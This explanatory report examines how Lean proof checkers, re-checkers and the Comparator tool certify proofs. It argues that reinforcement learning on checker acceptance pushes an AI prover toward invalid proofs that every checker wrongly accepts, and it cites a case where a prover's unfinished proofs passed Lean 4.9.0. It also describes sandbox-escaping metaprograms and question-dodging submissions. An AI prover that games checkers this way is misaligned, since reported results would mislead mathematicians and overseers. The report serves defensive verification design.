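# Shared weaknesses of proof checkers under reinforcement learning, and how to design checker ensembles against them

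## Proof checkers, re-checkers and the reward they give

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a program, called a proof checker or kernel, can decide whether every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians turned to such programs because human referees struggle with very long arguments. Twelve referees spent four years on the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and were only "99% certain" that it was correct. Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the proof, then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check it by machine, as Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

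Proof checkers have bugs, like other software. The usual remedy is to run the same proof through a re-checker, which is a second checker written separately by other programmers, often in another language. Several checkers used together form a checker ensemble, and unless the text says otherwise, a proof passes the ensemble only if every member accepts it. This approach relies on two teams being unlikely to make the same mistake. It developed for proofs written by people, who wanted their theorems to be true and came across checker bugs by accident. Many formal proofs now come from AI systems, and a developer can train such a system by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its output. An incorrect proof that every checker accepts then receives the same reward as a correct one.

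### How Lean checks a proof

This report's main example is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. The non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) develops it, and Lean's users maintain a shared mathematical library, Mathlib. By June 2026, Lean users had formalized more than 270,000 theorems, according to slides by Lean FRO (2026).

One example in de Moura's slides is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The user defines a number n to be odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1, states the theorem, and writes a few tactics, which are commands such as "take the k that the hypothesis provides" or "simplify both sides". A large program called the elaborator translates this human-readable source into a proof term, an expression in a much smaller core language. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression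 of that type, so the proof term here is a function. It takes a number k together with a proof that n = 2k + 1, and returns the number 2k² + 2k together with a proof that n·n = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The kernel works out the type of this function and checks that it matches the theorem as stated.

The kernel checks only the finished term, so a fault in the elaborator will usually produce a term that the kernel rejects. Lean's developers can therefore let the elaborator grow while keeping the kernel small. Lean is designed so that most of it stays outside the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be believed.

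Tactics are metaprograms, which are code that runs while Lean elaborates a file. A simple tactic tries each available hypothesis in turn to see whether it matches the goal. Users can write their own tactics, and these can do more than mathematics because Lean is a general-purpose language and metaprograms can open and change files. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) therefore warns that malicious code anywhere in a project "can spoil verification, destroy files, etc." Compiling a stranger's proof can run any code they put in it, so a clean compile alone is weak evidence that the proof is valid if its author wants to cheat.

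Inductive types matter because the code that handles them is among the more intricate parts of an otherwise small kernel. A user defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the only ways to build a member of the type. Lean FRO gives the example of `Cmd`, the commands of a toy programming language. It has four constructors: `skip`, which does nothing; `set`, which takes a variable name and an expression; `input`, which takes a variable name; and `seq`, which takes two commands and runs one after the other. From this list Lean derives a rule of induction: a property holds for all commands if it holds for every `skip`, `set` and `input`, and holds for a `seq` whenever it holds for both of its parts. The kernel has to get this rule right for any list of constructors it accepts. It also has to reject some lists. For example, a type whose constructor takes a function from that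 same type to falsehood would let anyone prove anything.

Once a project has compiled, a tool called lean4export can write its definitions, theorems and proof terms to a file. Re-checkers read this file, which contains terms to check but no metaprograms to run. Besides the reference kernel in C++, Lean FRO names nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. It also runs a public "arena" to which anyone can submit another kernel. According to its slides, having many kernels is useful because disagreement between them exposes bugs that a single kernel would miss. This is true, but a wrong proof that all the kernels accept produces no disagreement, so the method cannot detect it.

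### Comparator

A kernel can certify that a term proves some theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the reader wanted proved. Lean FRO built Comparator to close that gap, with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of competitions in which language models submit Lean proofs. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation page, describes it as a judge that compares two files. The Challenge file comes from the person who wants the proof and states the theorem with its proof left blank. The Solution file comes from whoever claims to have proved it. A short configuration lists the theorems to check and the axioms the solution may use, usually Lean's three standard ones.

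Comparator builds and exports both files, then compares every declaration that the theorem's statement relies on, directly or indirectly. Otherwise, a submitter could keep the wording of a theorem about primes but change the definition of "prime". Comparator also checks that the proof uses no axiom outside the list, which stops a submitter from assuming the result. Finally, it replays the solution through the Lean kernel.

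The build runs in a sandbox, landrun, which limits what the process can write to, because the Solution's metaprograms run at that stage and could otherwise rewrite the Challenge. Comparator works from exported files because Lean loads its own compiled files straight into memory and follows the pointers in them, which a sophisticated attacker could exploit. Replaying the exported proof inside Comparator's own process is less of a concern. According to the documentation, the worst that can happen at that point is that the kernel accepts something it should reject, and moving the kernel to another process would not prevent that.

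The guarantee rests on six assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts the Challenge file's imports and the project's build configuration.
- The user has not already compiled the Solution or any other hostile file, which might have altered the Challenge.
- The sandbox and the exporter are installed.
- The sandbox works, and the Solution does not escape from it.
- The Lean kernel is correct.
- The user is not running Comparator from a privileged account.

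The fourth matters in practice because, according to Reservoir, landrun has a vulnerability that is due to be fixed in Linux 7.1. Reservoir gives a command that guards against it until then.

Comparator can also run nanoda on the same proof, though this is off in the sample configuration. Enabling nanoda weakens the assumption "the Lean kernel is correct" to "the Lean or the nanoda kernel is correct". Re-checking is useful because only one of the kernels has to be correct, and nobody needs to know which. The other five assumptions don't change.

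### Invalid submissions and the shared set

Some notation makes the claim exact. The intended statement is the theorem that a person or a training task wanted proved. An invalid submission is a submission that does not prove the intended statement, and a checker's acceptance of one is a false acceptance. Write $F_i$ for the set of invalid submissions that checker $i$ accepts. The shared set of an ensemble of $n$ checkers is the intersection

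$$S = F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n,$$

the invalid submissions that every checker accepts. Adding a checker can shrink $S$ or leave it alone, and can never enlarge it.

Some strong claims about Lean amount to saying that $F_{\text{Lean}}$ contains no breach of the logic. Lean FRO's home page advertises a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness". Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, had two AI provers supply proofs about cryptographic code, and reasoned that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof. The "or" in Comparator's claim makes it weaker. If either kernel is correct, $F_{\text{Lean}} \cap F_{\text{nanoda}}$ contains no breach of the logic. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since both kernels could have bugs and the intersection would still be empty if no single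 submission got past both. The practical case for re-checking rests on this possibility, because few people would be confident that any particular kernel is perfect.

Some invalid submissions, however, are logically sound. In an example from Reservoir, a challenge requires a proposition P and a proof that P is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The intended answer for P is "true" or "false", but a solver can define P as the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The equivalence is then trivial, and every kernel correctly accepts the proof even though the question remains unanswered. This submission is in $F_i$ for every $i$, so adding or improving kernels would not exclude it. The documentation therefore tells users to have a further verifier, possibly a human, check every challenge that leaves a definition open.

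### Acceptance as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model by trial and score. In theorem proving, the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over the proofs it may submit, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training presents a statement $x$. The policy samples a proof $y$, usually many of them, and the checker returns accept or reject, which the training program turns into a reward $r(x,y)$ of 1 or 0. The simplest update follows the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

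$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

A rejected sample contributes zero to the update, and an accepted sample shifts the parameters to make that proof and similar ones more likely. Working systems usually subtract an average score first, which also makes rejected samples less likely, but the update still favours accepted proofs.

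With an ensemble, the reward is 1 only if all $n$ checkers accept. A submission that fools the first checker and no other earns nothing. A submission in $S$ earns 1. For a given statement, then, the expected reward is a sum of two probabilities:

$$J = \Pr(y \text{ is valid and every checker accepts it}) + \Pr(y \in S).$$

The update treats the two terms alike. Suppose that the policy makes 64 attempts at a theorem beyond its ability, and that 63 are honest failures and one happens to be a member of $S$. The update reinforces only that one. An invalid submission that is accepted is called an exploit, whether the policy had something like a plan to cheat or merely sampled an odd-looking submission, because the update is the same in both cases. When the acceptance rate rises during training, the rate alone does not show which of the two terms is growing.

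### The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

For most of Lean's history, a reader who doubted a proof could check the underlying mathematics instead, because most Lean proofs were translations of arguments that people already understood. That stopped being reliable in 2026. In September, Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI agents running its model Claude had written in eleven days. The theorem, at least, already had a human proof. Anthropic named Comparator and nanoda as two independent external checkers. Comparator replays proofs through Lean's own kernel, so together they amount to two implementations of the logic.

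The Riemann Hypothesis, open since 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and, instead of a paper, a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, by the count in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He acknowledged in the note that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around his own argument.

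The Lean and Mathlib communities responded the next day with a joint statement, endorsed by Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (IT之家, 2026) reprints it in full. The statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through four tests for any result claimed to have a Lean proof, which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on his blog on 12 November.

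The first test is whether the statement is the right one. It came from Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis there well before anyone had a proof to fit to it. Next, the library has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same export file. To test whether the code proves that statement and no other, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and the compare mode of the checker con-leche, found an exact match.

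The last test is whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. For this test, the statement lists Lean's official kernel, the checkers con-leche and con-ron, and several third-party checkers in different programming languages, all running on the inert export. Con-leche and con-ron also come with a machine-checkable argument that neither program ever accepts a wrong proof, provided set theory is consistent. If that guarantee holds for the programs as they actually run, it is worth more than another kernel that merely has a different author.

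Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. Nanoda accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three, HeadTopics reports. Lean4lean also passed every module, but five had to be rerun with a higher limit on computation steps. A rejection can therefore mean only that a checker reached a computation limit, and people who run ensembles will sometimes loosen a checker's settings to let a proof through. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

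The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's log showed the kernel's re-check of the full export still running on 22 November. According to unwire.hk, the kernel had replayed all the modules by then, so the statement may refer to that replay, or another volunteer's machine may have finished the full check first. The discrepancy matters little for this theorem. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being amiss at "approximately zero".

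Alpöge conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and expected it to shrink a great deal. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that by 29 November one team had cut it to about 76,000 lines and judged it correct. That is less than half a percent of the original, and a determined group could read it. On the day of the joint statement, however, nobody had read the argument, and confidence in it came from programs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a further two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

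Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concluded, as many readers will have, that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* supplied the premise that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Unnoticed bugs in every ordinary checker would not be very surprising, but they are not enough for a wrong proof to pass. The proof must also be in the shared set, meaning that every checker wrongly accepts it. Someone who is not looking for bugs would be very unlikely to produce such a proof. The joint statement contains nothing on how Anthropic trained Claude, and nothing in the public record suggests that this proof exploits a bug. But people will also infer truth from agreement among checkers for the next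 proof of this size, which may come from a policy trained on millions of graded attempts. What does acceptance by several checkers show when the prover's training rewarded acceptance?

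## What independence between checkers means and how it is estimated

Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one submission in 100,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a wrong proof gets past both, one in ten billion submissions, only if the checkers' failures are statistically independent. This is a much stronger condition than having different authors. Hindustan Times gave no figures when it called shared kernel bugs unlikely, but many readers will have done a similar multiplication themselves.

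### Independence under a distribution of submissions

Let $Q$ be a probability distribution over submissions, so that $Q(F_i)$ is the probability that the next submission to arrive is invalid and checker $i$ accepts it anyway. Checkers 1 and 2 fail independently under $Q$ if

$$Q(F_1 \cap F_2) = Q(F_1)\,Q(F_2).$$

Whether the checkers' failures are independent depends on the distribution of submissions $Q$ as much as on the checkers. Suppose there are 10,000 possible submissions, all equally likely. Checker 1 wrongly accepts 100 of them, checker 2 wrongly accepts 100, and exactly one submission is in both groups. Each checker fails with probability 1/100 and both fail with probability 1/10,000, so the failures are independent. Now suppose the same two checkers receive submissions from a source that sends the shared submission half of the time and valid proofs otherwise. Each checker now fails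 half of the time, always together with the other. If the failures were independent, both would fail only a quarter of the time.

People also call checkers independent when their authors never spoke to each other, when they share no code, or when they are written in different programming languages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain in a footnote about the "profligate" use of the word. Separate authorship can be established from the programs' history, but statistical independence depends on which submissions fool the programs and how often those submissions arrive. Separate code may well reduce the overlap between $F_1$ and $F_2$, since a fault in a C++ library cannot affect a Rust program that doesn't use the library, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

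### The large-number bug of 2022

The best-known argument for having several Lean kernels is a bug that one of them had and another did not. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives the history. Lean 3 had several external checkers, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel in any release. Lean 4 kept the C++ kernel but added features for speed, including fast arithmetic on large numbers. The redesign also made the old external checkers unusable, and some soundness bugs got in.

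The 2022 bug was in the large-number arithmetic. Lean defines the natural numbers by counting up from zero, which would make calculations with twenty-digit numbers impractically slow, so the kernel passes them to special code and accepts the answer without checking it. If the answer is wrong, the kernel has accepted a false equation, from which any statement can be proved. Because of the bug, the official kernel accepted a proof of a false statement, but Nanoda rejected the proof.

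The false proof was therefore in $F_{\text{Lean}}$ but not in $F_{\text{nanoda}}$, and an ensemble of the two would have rejected it. The case also fits Carneiro's general argument for reimplementation. He considers ordinary testing weak protection against unsoundness because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never thought anything could go wrong, but a second developer may have anticipated the problem.

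The episode is weaker evidence that re-checkers find such bugs. Carneiro describes Lean4Lean as the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one, and in 2024 he still listed nanoda among future checkers. Nanoda's result therefore probably came from a later test on a bug that people already knew about. More importantly, one bug that two programs don't share is little evidence of how often they share bugs. To estimate that rate, somebody has to write many programs for the same job and run them on many inputs.

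### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming, which long predates Lean, runs several separately written programs for one task and compares their outputs. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the two disagreed. A checker ensemble works the same way, rejecting a proof when its checkers disagree. Advocates of the method assumed that the versions would fail independently. Some concluded that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Cost kept the practice mostly within safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments now that language models make extra versions cheap. Extra proof checkers will presumably get cheaper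 too, so it matters how much each one would improve an ensemble's reliability.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, under instructions not to discuss it with each other. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, evaluates fifteen mostly geometrical conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the common mistakes.

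Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They compared the 241 results that each version produced on each input with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. They counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure.

The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times in a million. But 1,255 inputs defeated at least two versions, and two of those inputs defeated eight. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of version $i$, independence predicts that at least two versions fail on an input with probability

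$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

At the observed failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson reported a z-score (the distance from the prediction in standard deviations) of 100.51, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The tenfold excess hides large differences between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. Independence predicts 0.3 joint failures in a million inputs, but they failed together 323 times, so version 20 would have caught none of version 8's errors. Version 6, from Virginia, failed 1,149 times, and version 22, from Irvine, failed 9,656 times. They failed together on 15 inputs, close to the 11 that independence predicts. Both pairs combined a Virginia version with an Irvine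 one, so authorship could not have shown which pair would make a useful ensemble.

Some joint failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared mistake did not always lead to shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong at limited precision. Each of their versions failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but the fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

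*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many of the faults that produced joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. A list of the known bugs in two checkers is therefore a poor guide to $F_1 \cap F_2$, because two kernels can accept the same false proof without sharing a bug, or share a bug and seldom fail on the same proof.

### The dispute over the experiment

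The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that a "casual programming process" in a classroom was not N-version programming, that 200 tests were far too few, and that experiments at UCLA had produced different results. In one of those experiments, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

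In the *Reply*, Knight and Leveson defended the quality of their programs by pointing out that the versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007, much lower than in those UCLA experiments that had published a rate. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 tests were only an entry check. Knight and Leveson answered UCLA's different result by saying that UCLA had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures coincided. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the six programs little room to differ.

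The best answer came from a replication, which Eckhardt and colleagues reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. In an effort led by NASA, four universities had produced 20 programs from one specification, using a method close to UCLA's. A group that included Kelly ran the programs on 921,000 simulated inputs and also found that the failures were not independent.

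The objection that the participants were students is still partly valid, because specialists write proof checkers and nobody has run an experiment of this size with professionals. Knight and Leveson could answer it only with an anecdote about one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose faults coincided with those of a student who had none. We also can't assume that the factor of ten holds for Lean kernels, because it comes from one small Pascal program and one generator of random inputs. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the application they had used.

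They still found that redundancy helped. Groups of three versions, deciding by majority, failed 0.00004 of the time on average, about a seventeenth of the rate for single versions. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Programmers working independently can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

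Imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of these programs that fail on $x$. Now draw two programs at random, independently of each other. This is the most generous possible reading of "independently written". On a fixed input $x$, each program fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and the draws are independent, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The next input is itself random, with distribution $Q$, so the probability that both programs fail on it is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over $Q$. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, and therefore

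$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

$\mathbb{E}[\theta]$ is the average failure rate of a single program, so $\mathbb{E}[\theta]^2$ is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if $\theta$ has the same value on every input that occurs.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability ½(0.16) + ½(0.36) = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected under independence, because a tail on one coin makes it more likely that the second condition holds. Similarly, one program's failure makes it more likely that the input is hard.

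With rare failures the effect is much larger. Let $\theta$ be 0.1 on one input in 10,000 and zero on all others. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = 10^{-4} \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = 10^{-4} \times 0.1^2 = 10^{-6}.$$

A single program fails on one input in 100,000, and two programs fail together on one in a million. If their failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be $10^{-10}$, which is 10,000 times lower than the actual rate. Once the first program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second fails with probability 0.1 rather than $10^{-5}$. Each further program reduces the joint failure rate only by a factor of ten.

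| Programs that must all fail | Joint failure rate in the example | Rate predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-15}$ |
| 6 | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-30}$ |

It takes six programs to reach the joint failure rate that two would have if their failures were independent. If there are inputs on which every program in the population fails ($\theta(x) = 1$), adding programs can never bring the joint failure rate below the probability of those inputs.

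Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case for systems that decide by majority vote. On about 99% of inputs no program failed, and on the rest at most a tenth of programs did. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but seventeen were needed under their model. They also warn that even excellent programs can be far from independent if their few failures are concentrated on the same few inputs.

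Proof checking adds another reason why $\theta$ cannot be constant. A valid submission can't cause a false acceptance, so $\theta$ is zero on every valid submission. If $Q$ includes any valid proofs, a constant $\theta$ would have to be zero everywhere, which would mean that no checker ever fails. Restricting $Q$ to invalid submissions avoids this problem, but $\theta$ would then have to be the same for a proof with a crude gap and for one whose error depends on the finest details of inductive types, which is implausible.

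### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the developers use different methods, such as different languages or testing regimes. Method A then has its own failure function $\theta_A$ and method B has $\theta_B$. On a fixed input the two programs fail together with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$, and the average over inputs is

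$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The variance is now a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa, two programs, one from each method, can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

This could happen in the earlier example if the hard inputs were split into two equal halves, with programs from method A failing with probability 0.2 on one half and never on the other, and programs from method B doing the reverse. Each method would still have an average failure rate of $10^{-5}$, but the joint failure rate would be zero, below the $10^{-10}$ that independence predicts. If the separation were slightly imperfect, with failure rates of 0.19 and 0.01 instead of 0.2 and 0, the joint rate would be $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$.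 That is a fifth of the rate for two programs from the same method, but still 1,900 times what independence predicts, because both methods succeed on the many easy inputs. To beat independence here, each method would have to fail less than about once in 200,000 attempts on the inputs that are hard for the other.

Littlewood and two co-reviewers consider it debatable whether negative covariance has any practical use. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, but the reviewers call that case rather contrived. A modest but more useful result is that two different methods should give a lower joint failure rate than one method used twice, even if the covariance is positive, as long as the individual failure rates stay the same. If five versions are built with three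 methods, it is best to spread the methods as evenly as possible, as AABBC rather than AAABC.

The condition about individual failure rates matters when there is time to run only two checkers. If method B produces much worse programs than method A, a pair with one program from each may fail together more often than two programs from A. The condition is not a reason to avoid adding a third checker to an existing pair, since that can never enlarge the set of failures that all the checkers share.

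Diversity can also decline after the programs are written. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Knight and Leveson had suspected something similar when they found that about half of the faults in their programs involved two or more versions. Compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and miss the ones that many people make.

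### What anyone can measure

None of these formulas yields a number for a real ensemble, because nobody knows $\theta$. Estimating it for even one submission would take a large collection of separately written checkers. Lean users have only a handful, and they need results for those checkers rather than an average over all the checkers that might have been written. The same algebra holds for particular checkers if each is represented by a function that is 1 on the submissions where it fails and 0 elsewhere. The covariance of two such functions is the probability that both checkers fail minus the product of their individual failure probabilities, and it can be positive or negative. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two given versions may fail on separate inputs, even if the population they come from tends to fail together.

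Observing joint failures directly would take too many trials to confirm a rate as low as the $10^{-10}$ in the example. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses requires about 4,600 uses without a failure, and once in ten thousand requires 46,000. By the same rule, $10^{-10}$ requires 46 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability. Lean's record is far too short. Even if we knew for certain that all 270,000 theorems that Lean users had formalized by June 2026 were correctly proved, they would only support a joint failure rate below about 1 in 59,000 when treated as a sample of 270,000 submissions. We do not know for certain that they are all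 correctly proved. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had the gold program to compare with, whereas a false proof that every kernel accepts looks like any other theorem in the library.

A more practical method is to sort the inputs into classes and estimate each checker's failure rate within each class. For Lean, the classes might include proofs that use large-number arithmetic and proofs with complicated inductive types. One then multiplies the checkers' rates within each class and averages the products, weighting each class by how often it occurs. If the classes separate the hard inputs from the easy ones, this captures most of the dependence between checkers. In the worked example, a class containing exactly the hard inputs gives $10^{-4} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$, the correct answer. Classes are usually cruder than that, so Littlewood and colleagues treat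 the result as the lowest joint failure rate anyone may claim and expect the true rate to be higher.

All of these models and estimates also need the inputs to come from a fixed distribution. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume a "stationary" series of inputs, each a fresh draw from the same $Q$. Knight and Leveson used a random generator that had no information about where any version went wrong. Littlewood and colleagues insist that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that testing the program there does not establish its reliability in another. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with an extreme case. If $F$ is the set of inputs on which a program is wrong, the program is totally unreliable when every input it receives is in $F$ and perfectly reliable when none is.

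A fixed distribution $Q$ over submissions is a fair approximation for proofs written by people, because a kernel's bugs don't influence which lemma a mathematician tries to prove next. When a policy learns from the checkers' verdicts, $Q$ is the policy's own distribution, and every update changes it in response to what the checkers accepted.

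## How training on accepted proofs selects for shared weaknesses

People who defend computer networks could never assume a fixed distribution of inputs, because attackers choose what to send and how often. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied the covariance formula for two programs to intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for hostile activity. The algebra is the same as for ordinary software, but the inputs are now attacks. Littlewood and Strigini note that the attack population is "under the control of attackers", and that intruders who discover a hole may use it intensively until somebody fixes it.

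In the earlier example, one input in 10,000 is hard, each program fails on hard inputs with probability 0.1, and the two programs fail together on one input in a million. Someone who can recognize the hard inputs and sends only those raises the joint failure rate to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is ten thousand times higher, even though neither program has changed. If they then find one input on which both programs fail, they can make both fail every time by sending it again.

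Littlewood and Strigini describe a case in which redundancy can help against attackers. A service runs on several servers, any one of which can keep it going, like the Internet's thirteen root name servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, getting into all $N$ of them takes an attacker about $N$ times the work. But if one defect opens a back door in all of them, the extra servers add almost no work. For a checker ensemble, every member of the shared set is a defect of this kind.

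Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to produce the kinds of proofs its checker has accepted, even if the policy has no intent to attack the checker. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, GasStationManager (2025) concluded that a theorem prover will, with enough exploration, find a flaw in its checker and exploit it if doing so helps proofs pass. The thread followed the discovery that the Lean 4.9.0 compiler had accepted unfinished proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an episode that *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) summarizes.

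### The argument and its premises

With several checkers, the argument runs as follows.

1. The shared set $S$ is not empty.
2. The policy can produce some member of $S$.
3. Training rewards acceptance.
4. An exploit that fools only some of the checkers earns nothing, because all of them must accept.
5. Therefore, the exploits that training reinforces lie in $S$.

The conclusion follows almost by definition if training rewards only acceptance by the whole ensemble. Adding a checker still never enlarges $S$, so this is no argument for using fewer of them. But it is a reason not to judge an ensemble by the share of bogus proofs that an added checker catches. Even if nanoda rejects 999 of every 1,000 bogus proofs that get past the official kernel, training reinforces the remaining one, because it is the only one that earns a reward.

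The two kernels that Comparator can run shared at least one weakness in the summer of 2026. According to the release notes for version 4.33.1 of Lean (2026), a fault in the routine that decides whether a term is a proposition allowed a proof of `False`, the proposition that has no valid proof. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. Lean's developers fixed the fault and believe that lean4lean does not have it, so an ensemble with lean4lean as a third member would probably have rejected the proof.

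It is harder to say whether the patched programs still have a shared set. In May 2025, in the thread that GasStationManager started, Jason Rute questioned whether there will always be bugs. He thought that the code open to attack could be small and heavily inspected, and backed by further type checkers, translations into other logics and a formally verified kernel. Good standards would then leave only ingenious exploits, such as a true bug in the kernel. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers put out at least three releases that fixed soundness bugs in the kernel, so such bugs have turned out to be less unusual than he hoped. His remedy may still work. If con-leche's correctness guarantee holds for the program as it runs, an ensemble that includes con-leche has no breach of the logic in its shared set. The set would still contain submissions that answer the wrong question,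 such as the one that defines P as the Riemann Hypothesis.

Whether a policy can reach the shared set in practice depends largely on what the developer allows a submission to contain. A language model gives every string of symbols some positive probability, but a string with probability $10^{-300}$ will practically never be sampled. Version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit, and Comparator's users were safe from it. Six days later, version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026) fixed a bug that a metaprogram could exploit even through Comparator, though nanoda did not share it. A training environment that forbids metaprograms would probably have prevented a policy from exploiting either bug, but it would also have ruled out the custom tactics that some legitimate proofs use.

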